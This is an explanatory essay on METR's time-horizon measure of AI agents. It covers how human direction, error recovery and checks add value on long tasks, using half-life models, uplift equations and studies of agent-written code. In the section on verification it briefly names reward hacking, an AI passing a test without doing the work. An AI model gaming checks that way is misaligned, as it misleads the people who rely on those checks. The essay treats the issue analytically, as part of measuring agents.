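# How human judgment complements AI agents on long tasks

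## The argument and the measurement it is about

An AI agent is a language model joined to software, called a scaffold, that lets it act. The model reads an instruction, picks an action such as running a command or editing a file, gets the result and picks again, until it submits an answer or uses up its budget. Agents now write programs, analyse data and train other models, and the tasks they can finish without help have grown from seconds to hours long in a few years.

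The usual measure of that growth is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit research institute in Berkeley, introduced in 2025. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it has a stated chance, usually 50 percent, of succeeding alone. Task length is counted in the hours a skilled person would need. "Alone" means that nobody helps between the instruction and the final result, and a success on those terms is an autonomous success.

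Many people who use agents do not work that way. They start an agent, check on it, correct it, and decide when the result is good enough. Some of them argue that the time horizon therefore understates how useful an agent is to a person. Others think it overstates what agents can do, because the test tasks are tidier than real work. Both objections depend on how METR calculates the time horizon.

### How METR derives a time horizon

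The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), began with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and working out the rules for converting one data format into another, then writing the script, takes 56 minutes. One of the longest tasks, at about eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster on a graphics processor. David Rein, a co-author, described another to Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, in which the engineer has to work out how someone scrambled a neural network's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its inputs) and repair them.

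METR then times professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, as they do the tasks. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents will get, and asks them to work fast. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating. The first study drew on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For the 21 tasks with no usable human time, researchers estimated one.

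Next the agents try the same tasks, about eight runs each in the original study and six in METR's current procedure. A program scores each run, and every score becomes a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets the pass mark at a human level. For the eight-hour machine-learning tasks, that level is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Last comes the curve. METR fits a logistic function, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for probabilities, to each agent's passes and fails:

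p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fit supplies h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 1 and natural logarithms, the formula reduces to h / (h + t). An agent with an eight-hour horizon would then succeed on 80 percent of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and a quarter of 24-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon would be two hours, four times shorter than its 50 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap of four to six times in real models.

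### What the number does not mean

An eight-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a human about eight hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its measurements, explains that the agent itself does not work for eight hours, and that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The long tasks METR cares about are those in which each step depends on earlier ones, like debugging a system where every fix exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could split them.

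The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to someone who knows the project, and the tasks come from a few technical fields, so the time horizon is not a share of jobs either. Thomas Kwa, who co-led the original study, wrote in a METR (2026) note on the measure's limits that horizons for computer work that depends on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter.

A 50 percent success rate is an average over tasks, and the model's chance on any one task may be far from even. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR found that the model passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. A person who gave GPT-5 a two-hour job was therefore often giving it something it would either consistently complete or consistently fail, without knowing which.

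The measurement is also quite uncertain. Kwa put the usual error at a factor of two in each direction and growing. METR (2026), in a check of modelling choices published in March, found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The scale is uneven too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to thirty is a much smaller advance than going from thirty minutes to five hours.

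### The argument in four premises

None of METR's tasks includes a conversation with a person. Kwa raises the consequence himself: if an agent had a three-year horizon, would it replace someone who gets ordinary feedback from a manager, or someone who gets none? The tests have no answer, he writes, because they contain no such exchange. The case for adjusting the number upward starts in that gap. In premises, it goes like this:

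1. Long tasks tend to fail at a few points, where the agent lacks direction, error recovery or stopping judgment.
2. People are comparatively good at supplying these.
3. Supplying them costs a person less than doing the task.
4. So an agent that fails alone can still have large assisted value, meaning that a person who works with it saves time, gets better results or completes more tasks.

An invented example illustrates the terms. A researcher at a water company wants a model that identifies urgent customer messages. The current model catches 60 percent of them, she needs 75 percent, and she would expect the improvement to take her eight hours. She gives the job to an agent.

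The agent plans to train a much larger model. She knows that until the rule changed last winter, clerks marked every complaint about low pressure as urgent, which isn't recorded in the files. She tells the agent to drop the old labels first. This is an example of direction, which means choosing the goal, approach and priorities, and changing them as results come in.

Later the catch rate jumps to 97 percent, and the agent records the gain and builds on it. The figure looks absurd to her. It turns out that customers often send the same complaint twice, so the training data contains copies of the test messages. She has the agent return to the last version before the jump, remove the duplicates and continue from there. Noticing that work has gone wrong and getting it back to a sound state is called error recovery.

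By the afternoon the rate is 76 percent, and the agent is still launching runs with slightly different settings, each of which moves the rate up or down by a point. She reads twenty of the messages it misses, decides that her colleagues would disagree about most of them, and ends the work. Stopping judgment is the ability to decide correctly whether work is finished, should be abandoned or needs more effort. If the agent had quit at 68 percent with a confident summary, she would have used the same ability to send it back.

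Each of her inputs is an intervention. Suppose they took forty minutes altogether. Without them, the agent would have submitted the 97 percent model, a test on fresh messages would have revealed its flaw, and the run would have been recorded as a failure, the same as a run that produced nothing. But the example is designed to support the argument, since she spots the duplicates quickly, nothing else is wrong, and the forty minutes are made up. Each premise still needs its own evidence.

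There is a little evidence for the first claim, and it is old. Kwa and colleagues read the transcripts of 63 failed runs, 31 by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Of GPT-4's failures, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed, 8 from giving up too early and 4 from poor planning or a poor choice of tool. For o1 the counts were 2, 16 and 6. These categories cover about three quarters of each model's failures and correspond roughly to missing error recovery, stopping judgment and direction, though Kwa and colleagues do not make that comparison themselves. Nearly all the other failures were reasoning mistakes. The categories don't show whether a brief comment from a person would have rescued the run. An agent that gives up in the third hour of an eight-hour task might have kept making mistakes for the remaining five hours, in which case fixing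 a few points would not have been enough.

"Comparatively" in the second premise has to mean that people are better than the agent at some of these decisions, not only that they are less slow at judging than at coding. If the agent made the better choice at every fork, a person who stepped in would only do harm. On METR's longer tasks, about half of human attempts succeeded (286 of 558), although Kwa says that many of the failures had causes that had little to do with the task. Knowing the project seems to matter a great deal. When METR timed people fixing issues in its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The water company's researcher caught the labelling problem because she worked there, and a stranger with the same degree would probably have missed it. The premise is therefore most plausible for people working on projects they already know,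 but the tests are designed to give people unfamiliar ones.

Kwa's note bears most directly on the third premise, which concerns the human effort that interventions take, and it is discouraging. He writes that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work. He adds that some tasks, where reliability is critical and the result is hard to verify, are worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more. Turning a horizon into a speed-up would require recording how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves. Checking the agent's work takes time even when a person finds no problems, and the premises leave out the calculation of how often a check is worthwhile.

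If the first three hold, the fourth follows, but only as the claim that an autonomous failure *can* hide assisted value. How much it hides, and how often, is an empirical question, and a pass-or-fail mark discards the information that would help answer it.

### Better than whom?

People who say that a human and an AI "do better together" may mean that the team beats the AI alone, the human alone, or both. In the water company example, we can score each arrangement by its chance of producing a sound model by the end of the day. Suppose the researcher has an 80 percent chance alone, the agent has 30 percent alone, and the two have 60 percent together. The team beats the agent alone, so her judgment adds something, but by this measure she would do better working alone. Now suppose a stronger agent has a 90 percent chance alone and 85 percent with her help. The team beats the researcher alone,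 so the agent is useful to her, but her interventions lower its chance of success. If the pair instead reached 95 percent, they would do better together than either does alone, which is called complementarity.

The choice of score matters as much as the choice of comparison. A 60 percent chance of success that takes forty minutes of a person's time may be better than an 80 percent chance that takes eight hours, if failures do little harm and are easy to spot.

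The conclusion about assisted value compares the human-agent team with the person alone, while the premises about judgment compare it with the agent alone. So a study in which workers speed up when they get an agent supports the conclusion but provides little evidence for the premises, since the agent may have done everything that mattered. If human hints raise an agent's success rate, that supports the premises, but the person may still have lost time giving the hints.

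### The opposing correction

METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than paid work. They are self-contained, they state what counts as success, and a program can mark them. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that at work, goals may shift, it can be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether it was done well. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reviews differences that METR's own researchers listed, including that no task involves dealing with other agents and that mistakes have serious consequences in only a few. It concludes that the benchmark is almost no guide to whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from company records that, at 80 percent success, published horizons are many times longer than the research tasks agents can really handle. The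 counterpart at 50 percent is the observed horizon, the task length at which success falls to one half in real usage records rather than in a fixed test. If it is far below the test figure, adjusting a published horizon upward to allow for the human partner may move it in the wrong direction.

The two corrections can both be right, because one concerns how often agents succeed alone outside the laboratory and the other concerns what a person gains from an agent that does not. Reports from inside AI companies already hint at a mixture of autonomous work and assistance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, while people remain central to the work. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says METR's investigation traced much of Anthropic's acceleration to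 researchers who use models as assistants, with signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

A messier task also strengthens some of the argument's premises and weakens others. Suppose nobody at the water company had written down what "urgent" means. The agent would be less likely to succeed alone, and the researcher's knowledge of what the company cares about would matter more. But she could not use a test set to settle whether the model was any good. She would have to read hundreds of messages instead, which could use up the hours the agent had saved her.

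## A model of a long task with human checks

How often it is worth checking an agent's work depends on how fast its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, suggested a simple model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which an agent has the same risk of ruining a task in every minute of it. The minutes are the time a person would take to do the task, as in METR's task lengths.

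### The half-life model

If the risk per minute is constant, the chance of success halves with each further stretch of a fixed length, as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample does:

P(success) = 2^(−T/H)

T is the length of the task and H is the agent's 50 percent time horizon, which in this model is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

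The formula suits a long task made up of subtasks, where failing any one of them fails the whole task. Ord took its fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. On the same tasks, people succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half. A constant risk of failure would put their success rate at 6 percent at twelve hours, but it was still above 20 percent. People may be better at repairing failed steps, which the argument for assisted value requires. But Ord also suggested that the slow decline could come from METR pooling people of different ability, since the success rate of a mixed group can fall this slowly even if each person has a constant risk.

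He claimed only that the formula was roughly accurate. It puts the 80 percent horizon at about a third of the 50 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured a wider gap, so agents were less dependable on short tasks than a constant risk implies. Outside METR's tasks, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses the same formula as a baseline for AI systems on mathematical puzzles. It warns that solving such a puzzle often depends on one correct idea rather than a long derivation without errors.

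### Checks on an eight-hour task

The calculations below apply Ord's formula to human checks, which he does not do himself, and use invented numbers. The task would take a person eight hours, and the agent's horizon is two hours. Each check takes the person 15 minutes and always shows correctly whether the work is sound. When work fails a check, the agent discards everything since the last successful check and does it again. The person does no other work on the task.

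With a single check at the end, the agent's chance of success is 2^(−4), or one in sixteen. It needs sixteen attempts on average, and the person spends four hours checking them. If the task is divided into four two-hour stages with a check after each, the agent has an even chance at each stage and needs two attempts per stage on average. That makes eight checks, which take the person two hours. The person would need eight hours to do the task unaided, so using the agent saves six hours, even though it fails the whole task alone 15 times out of 16 and the person only accepts work or sends it back.

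| Time between checks | Agent's chance per stage | Expected checks | Human time | Agent's work, in human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 h (end only) | 6% | 16 | 4 h | 128 |
| 4 h | 25% | 8 | 2 h | 32 |
| 2 h 40 min | 40% | 7.6 | 1 h 53 min | 20 |
| 2 h | 50% | 8 | 2 h | 16 |
| 1 h | 71% | 11.3 | 2 h 50 min | 11 |
| 30 min | 84% | 19 | 4 h 45 min | 10 |

Checking every half hour takes more of the person's time than checking only at the end. The best schedule has three stages. Calculus gives the general rule that the person spends the least time when the agent runs for about 1.44 times its horizon between checks. At that length the agent's chance of success is 37 percent, so the person should expect to reject most of what comes back.

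The result depends on how long each check takes. If each took an hour, the eight checks of the two-hour schedule would take eight hours, and the person might as well do the job alone. Checking only at the end stops saving time once a check takes 30 minutes. For long tasks, even the best schedule saves no time once a check takes longer than about half the horizon.

Whether a midpoint check saves human time also depends on the agent's horizon. With one check at the end, the expected number of checks is 2^(T/H). Adding a check halfway makes it 2 × 2^(T/2H), which is smaller only when the task is more than twice as long as the horizon (T > 2H). On an eight-hour task, then, a midpoint check saves human time if the horizon is under four hours and wastes it if the horizon is longer. The end check is still needed, but the total time spent on it falls as the horizon grows. An agent with an eight-hour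 horizon needs two attempts on average, which take half an hour of the person's time to check.

Mid-task checks keep one advantage past that point, because they always reduce the work the agent has to redo. If the agent works eight times as fast as a person, the end-only schedule in the table involves 16 hours of waiting and the two-hour schedule involves two. Computing also costs money. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the best interval between checks when an agent must redo everything since the last sound point, counting computing costs but not human time. The formula is related to those engineers use to decide how often a supercomputer should save its work. In experiments with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the paper's forecasts identified the cheapest interval at every checking price tested. A program did the checking, though, so the experiments provide little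 evidence about what human checks cost.

### Whether the risk is constant

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant risk. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with one more parameter, k, which changes the formula to this:

P(success) = 2^(−(T/H)^k)

This formula matches the old one when k is 1, but when k is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

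The case for mid-task checks is much weaker if an agent becomes less likely to fail once it survives the first hours. With k = 0.6, the agent in the example has a one-in-five chance of completing the whole task, so checking only at the end takes about five checks. Checking after each of four stages still takes eight, because the agent goes through the risky opening four times. A midpoint check now saves human time only on tasks longer than about six horizons, or twelve hours here. METR's own curve, with slope β = 1, also gives the agent a one-in-five chance, but with that curve, adding mid-task checks never brings the total below that of checking only at the end.

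So far, we have assumed that a curve drawn across many tasks also describes how risk changes within a single task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows why this is unsafe. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard and half are easy, and each kind has its own constant risk of failure. At short lengths, the agent succeeds on some of both. At long lengths, it fails nearly all the hard tasks, so its successes come from the easy ones and the average curve flattens as if the risk had fallen. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that any curve of METR's form with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks with constant risks, but also from tasks in which the risk rises.

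Repeated runs of the same task can separate these cases, under some assumptions that the data cannot confirm. For the five strongest models in METR's original data release, Zhao's estimates suggest that the risk rises within the task. In the newer, larger release, the result depends on the source of the human times, and it disappears for all ten strong models when Zhao keeps only tasks that METR actually timed. A rising risk could mean that errors compound, or that difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a human needs. Zhao thinks only experiments on the same task at several lengths would settle it.

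The value of k makes a large difference to when a check is worthwhile. If k is 1.5, roughly Zhao's middle estimate for the newer data, a midpoint check saves human time on any task longer than about 1.3 times the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If k is 0.6, it saves time only on tasks longer than six times that length. A published horizon is compatible with either value of k.

### Failures that a retry does not fix

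The calculations so far also assume that repeated attempts at a task are independent, but METR's runs aren't. Zhao cites a count from Fithian's work on the METR data, in which all of a model's runs at a task had the same result in 83 percent of cases. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60 percent. GPT-5's results near its horizon show this pattern.

Suppose the four stages of the eight-hour task follow GPT-5's pattern, so that each stage is equally likely to be one the agent always passes, one it always fails or one it passes half the time. The average success rate per stage is still 50 percent. But only about one such task in five has no stage that the agent always fails. In the rest, the agent will never finish, however many times a person asks for another attempt.

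A sensible person would eventually give up on the agent and do the stage by hand, which takes two hours. After one failure, the chance that a second attempt succeeds is one in six instead of one in two. A retry then takes a 15-minute check and saves 20 minutes of manual work on average, so it is barely worthwhile. After two failures, the chance is one in ten and the expected saving is only 12 minutes, so the person should take over. Under this rule, the whole job takes the person 4 hours and 50 minutes, compared with two hours when failures are random. Someone who could recognise the hopeless stages in advance and do them by hand from the start would need 3 hours and 40 minutes. The 70-minute difference is one measure of the value of judging when to stop, in a case built to make that judgment matter.

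When people ask the agent to try again after a failed check, they also explain what went wrong. One remark about the old labels might turn a stage the agent always fails into one it always passes, and the person's help would then be worth far more than calculated here. Experiments are needed to find out whether remarks have this effect.

### What checks miss and what they cost

The least realistic assumption in the example is that the person's checks are perfect. Suppose instead that each check misses 20 percent of errors. At each two-hour stage, half the agent's attempts are sound and pass, and a fifth of the unsound half also pass, so five of every six accepted stages are sound. All four accepted stages are then sound only 48 percent of the time. If the person checks only at the end, an accepted job is sound 25 percent of the time. With a check at every stage, each check would have to catch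 nearly 99 percent of errors for the whole job to be sound 95 percent of the time.

Missed errors often become apparent later, as when the water company's catch rate jumped to 97 percent, but these figures assume they never do. When one does, the person has to work out how far back the problem goes, which is a different job from accepting or rejecting a stage. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models this process. At each check, the user confirms the result or, if it looks wrong, inspects the steps one at a time to find and correct the first bad one. The agent then redoes only the steps after it. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to place the checks where they take the least of the user's time.

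Finding the first error saves much repetition. In the eight-hour example with constant risk, the agent makes 2.8 fatal errors on average. If the person checks only at the end but finds and fixes the earliest error each time, the expected number of checks drops from sixteen to 3.8. Those checks take just under an hour, plus the repairs. This uses less of the person's time than checking every two hours and restarting failed stages, provided each error takes less than about 23 minutes to find and fix. The water company's researcher might manage that because she knew her data, but a stranger reading six hours of somebody else's code probably would not.

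How checking time grows with the amount of work being checked matters just as much. If checking a stage took an eighth of the time a human would need to do it, checking only at the end would require sixteen one-hour checks, which is twice the time of doing the job by hand. Checking every two hours would still take two hours in total, checking every hour would take about 85 minutes, and the total would keep falling as checks became more frequent. Real checks presumably have a fixed part, such as remembering what the agent was doing, and a part that grows with the work, so the best interval is shorter than 1.44 horizons, but nobody can tell from a benchmark how much shorter.

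Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, assume the opposite, that a check takes the same effort however much work it covers. For example, when a data scientist has an AI draft a report, verifying it takes the same effort if the AI also ran the analysis behind it, though the AI is then less likely to have got everything right. On that assumption, a firm may sensibly give the AI a step that a person would do better, because keeping the step human would break the chain and add another check. Small improvements in the AI may bring little gain until a longer chain becomes worthwhile, and then the AI takes over several steps at once. Similarly, in the eight-hour example, the best number of stages drops from three to two when the horizon passes about 2.3 hours and from two to one at four hours.

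Demirer and colleagues find that steps done by AI cluster together in documented business processes more than they would by chance, as their theory predicts. The assumption that a check takes the same effort however long the agent has worked seems right where people can judge the work from the output alone. For example, a test on new messages would expose the water company's duplicated data whether the agent had worked for one hour or six. The assumption seems wrong where somebody has to read how the work was done.

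Some tasks also have no good place to stop and check. Halfway through a debugging job, for example, there may be nothing to inspect except a list of things that did not work. Dividing a job into stages treats two hours from its middle as equivalent to a separate two-hour task, but METR chooses tasks that cannot be trivially split. Epoch AI, a research institute, calls it absurd to suppose that a system that can do every one-second task can do every job, because each piece of a divided job depends on context from the others and it is hard to tell which piece caused a failure.

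### From a horizon to a speed-up

In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa warns that rarer interventions will each take more work. In the eight-hour example, doubling the agent's horizon from two hours to four cuts the number of checks from eight to four. If each check then took half an hour instead of 15 minutes, the person would still spend two hours checking, and the better agent would save them no time. Kwa doesn't estimate how much more work each intervention will take. If each check took less than twice as long, the person would save some time, but less than the hour saved if checks still took 15 minutes.

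The records of people's time that Kwa wants would go into what he calls the uplift equation. In the version for a programmer who reads everything the AI writes, it is:

speed-up = t_H / (t_prompt + t_gen + t_check + p_fail × t_H)

The numerator is the time the person would need alone. The denominator adds the time to write the instruction, the time the AI takes to produce the code, the time to check it and make small corrections, and the time to write the code by hand multiplied by the chance that the person rejects the AI's version.

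An agent with a two-hour horizon fails at a two-hour job half the time, and the person then has to do the job, which adds an hour on average. If the instruction takes 5 minutes, the agent's work 15 and the check 15, the total is 95 minutes, a speed-up of 1.26. With a four-hour horizon, the half-life formula puts the chance of failure at 29 percent, and the speed-up rises to 1.7. An agent that never failed would reach only 3.4, because the 35 minutes of prompting, waiting and checking would remain. In this equation, a longer horizon lowers the chance of failure but doesn't directly change those 35 minutes.

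In the second version of the model, people stop reading all the code, so the added chance of a bug multiplied by the time lost to a bug replaces the time spent checking. If a bug takes 20 hours to fix, a 15-minute check is worthwhile once it lowers the chance of a bug by 1.25 percentage points. Kwa's 98 percent threshold for some tasks makes sense when bugs take that long to fix. In the third version, a program can verify the result with little effort, and the remaining danger is reward hacking, in which an AI passes the test without doing the work.

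The equation leaves out the benefits of an agent other than saved time, such as work people could not have done themselves. It also counts all waiting time as lost. A person who writes email or starts a second agent while the first one runs loses less time, although supervising several agents requires remembering what each was doing.

### The share that stays human

Suppose a person has to do a fifth of a job. Even if the agent did the rest instantly, the job would still take a fifth as long as before, so the speed-up can never exceed five. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Gains shrink long before the limit. An agent that does its share four times as fast as a person makes the whole job 2.5 times as fast, and one that works ten times as fast makes it only about 3.6 times as fast.

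Checks are part of the human share. In the two-hour schedule they take two of the eight hours, so the person gains at most a factor of four. A longer horizon reduces the time spent on checks. With an eight-hour horizon and one check per attempt, they take half an hour, and the limit rises to sixteen. But a longer horizon does not by itself shorten the time that the water company's researcher spends deciding what "urgent" should mean. If direction takes a fixed fifth of the job, the person gains at most a factor of five, however long the horizon becomes.

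Economists doubt that the share is fixed, since people rearrange their work when part of it becomes quicker to do. Kwa (2026) tests the strict version of the limit against Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumes that they used to spend half their time coding. If each unit of code needed a fixed amount of thinking, writing and discussion, and AI sped up only the coding, code output could at most have doubled. An eightfold rise would be impossible, so the other work must limit output less strictly than the strict version assumes.

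How soft this limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily more of one input makes up for having less of another. At zero, more of one input can't make up for less of the other, as with left and right shoes, and Amdahl's law holds exactly. At an elasticity of 1, the researcher's whole output speeds up by 8 raised to the power of the coding share. That share is one half, so the speed-up is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa finds a speed-up between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities from 0.5 to 2. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code more than important code, and to about 2 if AI code is also nearly twice as long for the same function.

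He says some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his analysis, and lines of code are a weak basis for it. He reports that people at METR generate a lot of code they would never have bothered to write by hand, and his calculation assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly.

His formula also shows that the five-times limit rises with the elasticity. If a fifth of the work stays human and the rest costs nothing, the limit is 5 at an elasticity of zero, about 8.5 at 0.25 and 25 at 0.5. At 1 there is no limit. The elasticity is hard to measure, and a small difference in it greatly changes what a much better agent could be worth.

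In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate that number at 0.25 for software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and matched each one who took up AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents produced about 17 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), but only 1.3 times as many releases. In their model, even unlimited automation of code-writing gives a finite gain.

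Kwa's square-root rule would turn a seventeenfold increase in code into about four times the output, far more than 1.3 times. The two studies cover different people, and counting releases is a crude measure that may miss improvements in quality. The developers also chose to adopt the tools, which matching can only partly correct for. Still, the comparison suggests that the amount of code is a poor measure of finished work outside a laboratory like Anthropic, and possibly inside one. Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to the later stages of reviewing changes and launching the product, where a person still has to judge whether the work is good enough.

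## Tests of agents working alone

The GitHub developers lost most of their gains at the stage where someone judges whether work is good enough. Agents also did worst on judgment in METR's latest tests, published on 20 November 2026 after its older tasks had become too easy. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged the older suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but no task was longer than 30 hours. The old chart of time horizons ended in May 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, as Fithian notes, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

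To locate an agent's 50 percent point, METR needs some tasks that the agent completes and some that it fails. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee reports that METR estimated 12 hours for this model, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR described the measurement at the time as "extremely noisy."

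### The November 2026 update

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on skills that matter for speeding up AI research. Two weeks before that post, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how much faster AI makes research at the company.

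*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article about METR's new tests. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. The length of task that models could complete had been doubling about every four months, and on some skills they are still improving exponentially. They did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding.

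METR included two such judgment tasks, both from work that AI researchers might want to automate. In one, the models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In the other, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

Designing an evaluation is largely a matter of direction, since the designer has to decide what is worth measuring. The models' failure at it fits the argument's first premise, that agents lack direction. It is weaker evidence for the second, that people are good at supplying it, because a capable outsider with the same instructions might also have produced nothing METR's staff wanted. The staff know which evaluations METR already has and which questions it cannot yet answer. A design that needs an hour of revision and a worthless one also both count as not "useful", though the difference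 would matter a lot to a person working with the model.

Scoring an argument is closer to what a person does when checking an agent's work, which is to judge the quality of something that has no answer key. If models are worse than people at this, a second model could not fully replace a person who reads an agent's essay or research plan. However, two tasks are a small sample, and if the standard for a good score was a human judgment, the humans started with an advantage.

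The lag is probably due in part to how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and gets a reward for success, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to show, such as in choosing a new research direction. Naam points out that benchmarks have a similar bias, since a program can only mark clear-cut tasks. Together, these points imply that the usual tests measure agents on the kind of work where they are likely to improve fastest. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

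### Code that passes its tests

METR compared the two kinds of scoring on the same work in its August 2025 *Research Update*. The test used 18 issues, or requested code changes, from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a library of eight million lines, and three from Hypothesis, which has about 100,000. The projects' maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025 with a time horizon of about an hour.

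METR first scored the agent's code automatically, using the tests that maintainers had written for their own solution to each issue. The agent, which could not see these tests, passed them in 38 percent of runs, with a margin of error of plus or minus 19 points. This is about the rate expected from its time horizon. Under METR's formula with a slope of 1, an agent with a one-hour horizon would pass 43 percent of tasks that take 1.3 hours. By this score, the real issues were no harder than METR's benchmark tasks of similar length.

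For the second score, researchers read one randomly chosen run per issue and judged whether a maintainer could merge it (add it to the project) without substantial further work. They reviewed 15 runs and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. With so few runs, the agent's true rate could be above zero. A true rate of 18 percent would produce 15 failures in a row about one time in twenty, but even 18 percent is far below the average of 38 percent.

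One of the issues asks for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting characters such as emoji, which a computer may store as several units. The maintainers wrote 26 tests for it, including tests of skin-tone emoji, Hindi and Chinese text, and negative positions. Unlike the maintainers' version, the agent's version checks the type of every argument. It also lists all the character boundaries in the text before it cuts, whereas the maintainers' version counts the characters, then steps through the text to the end of the requested piece. A reviewer has to decide whether the extra checks belong there and whether the different method is acceptable. The tests also cannot show whether the agent documented the function properly.

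METR sorted the problems in the 15 runs into five kinds:

| Problem | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every run had at least three of these problems, and three of the fifteen runs had all five. One of the four runs that passed the maintainers' tests still got part of the core function wrong. The other problems were about as common in runs that passed as in runs that failed, so passing the tests was weak evidence about the quality of the rest of the work.

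### How much work was left for a person

METR also estimated how long a person would need to bring each run up to the standard for merging. The average was 42 minutes. Runs that had passed the tests would have taken 26 minutes on average, and none of them less than 15. The average for the runs that failed works out to about 48 minutes.

The maintainers took about 78 minutes per issue on their own. A person starting from an average failed run would therefore have saved time overall if writing the instructions, waiting for the agent and reading its output took less than half an hour. For a run that passed, the limit would have been 52 minutes. This supports the claim that a failed run can still be useful, even though the automatic score for those eleven runs was zero. The comparison is rough because I used the same 78 minutes for both groups, and the issues the agent failed were probably longer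 than the ones it passed.

The estimates are also very rough and subjective, according to METR. The researchers who made them did not maintain the projects, and they had the finished human solution, which showed them what was missing. A person doing the work for the first time would have to find the faults before fixing them. In a separate METR trial that included the same two projects, experienced developers worked more slowly when they could use AI, and METR suspects that unfinished code of this kind is part of the reason.

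Most of the remaining work was not intellectually hard. METR notes that each problem might be easy to fix alone, for example by telling the agent that it forgot the documentation, but a run is ready only when every problem is fixed. A formatting program can find most formatting faults automatically. METR also thinks that project-specific instructions with good examples might close some of the gap. A person would write these once and reuse them on every issue. So some of what people contributed in 2025 may have been knowledge that nobody had yet written down for the agent, and that contribution shrinks once someone does.

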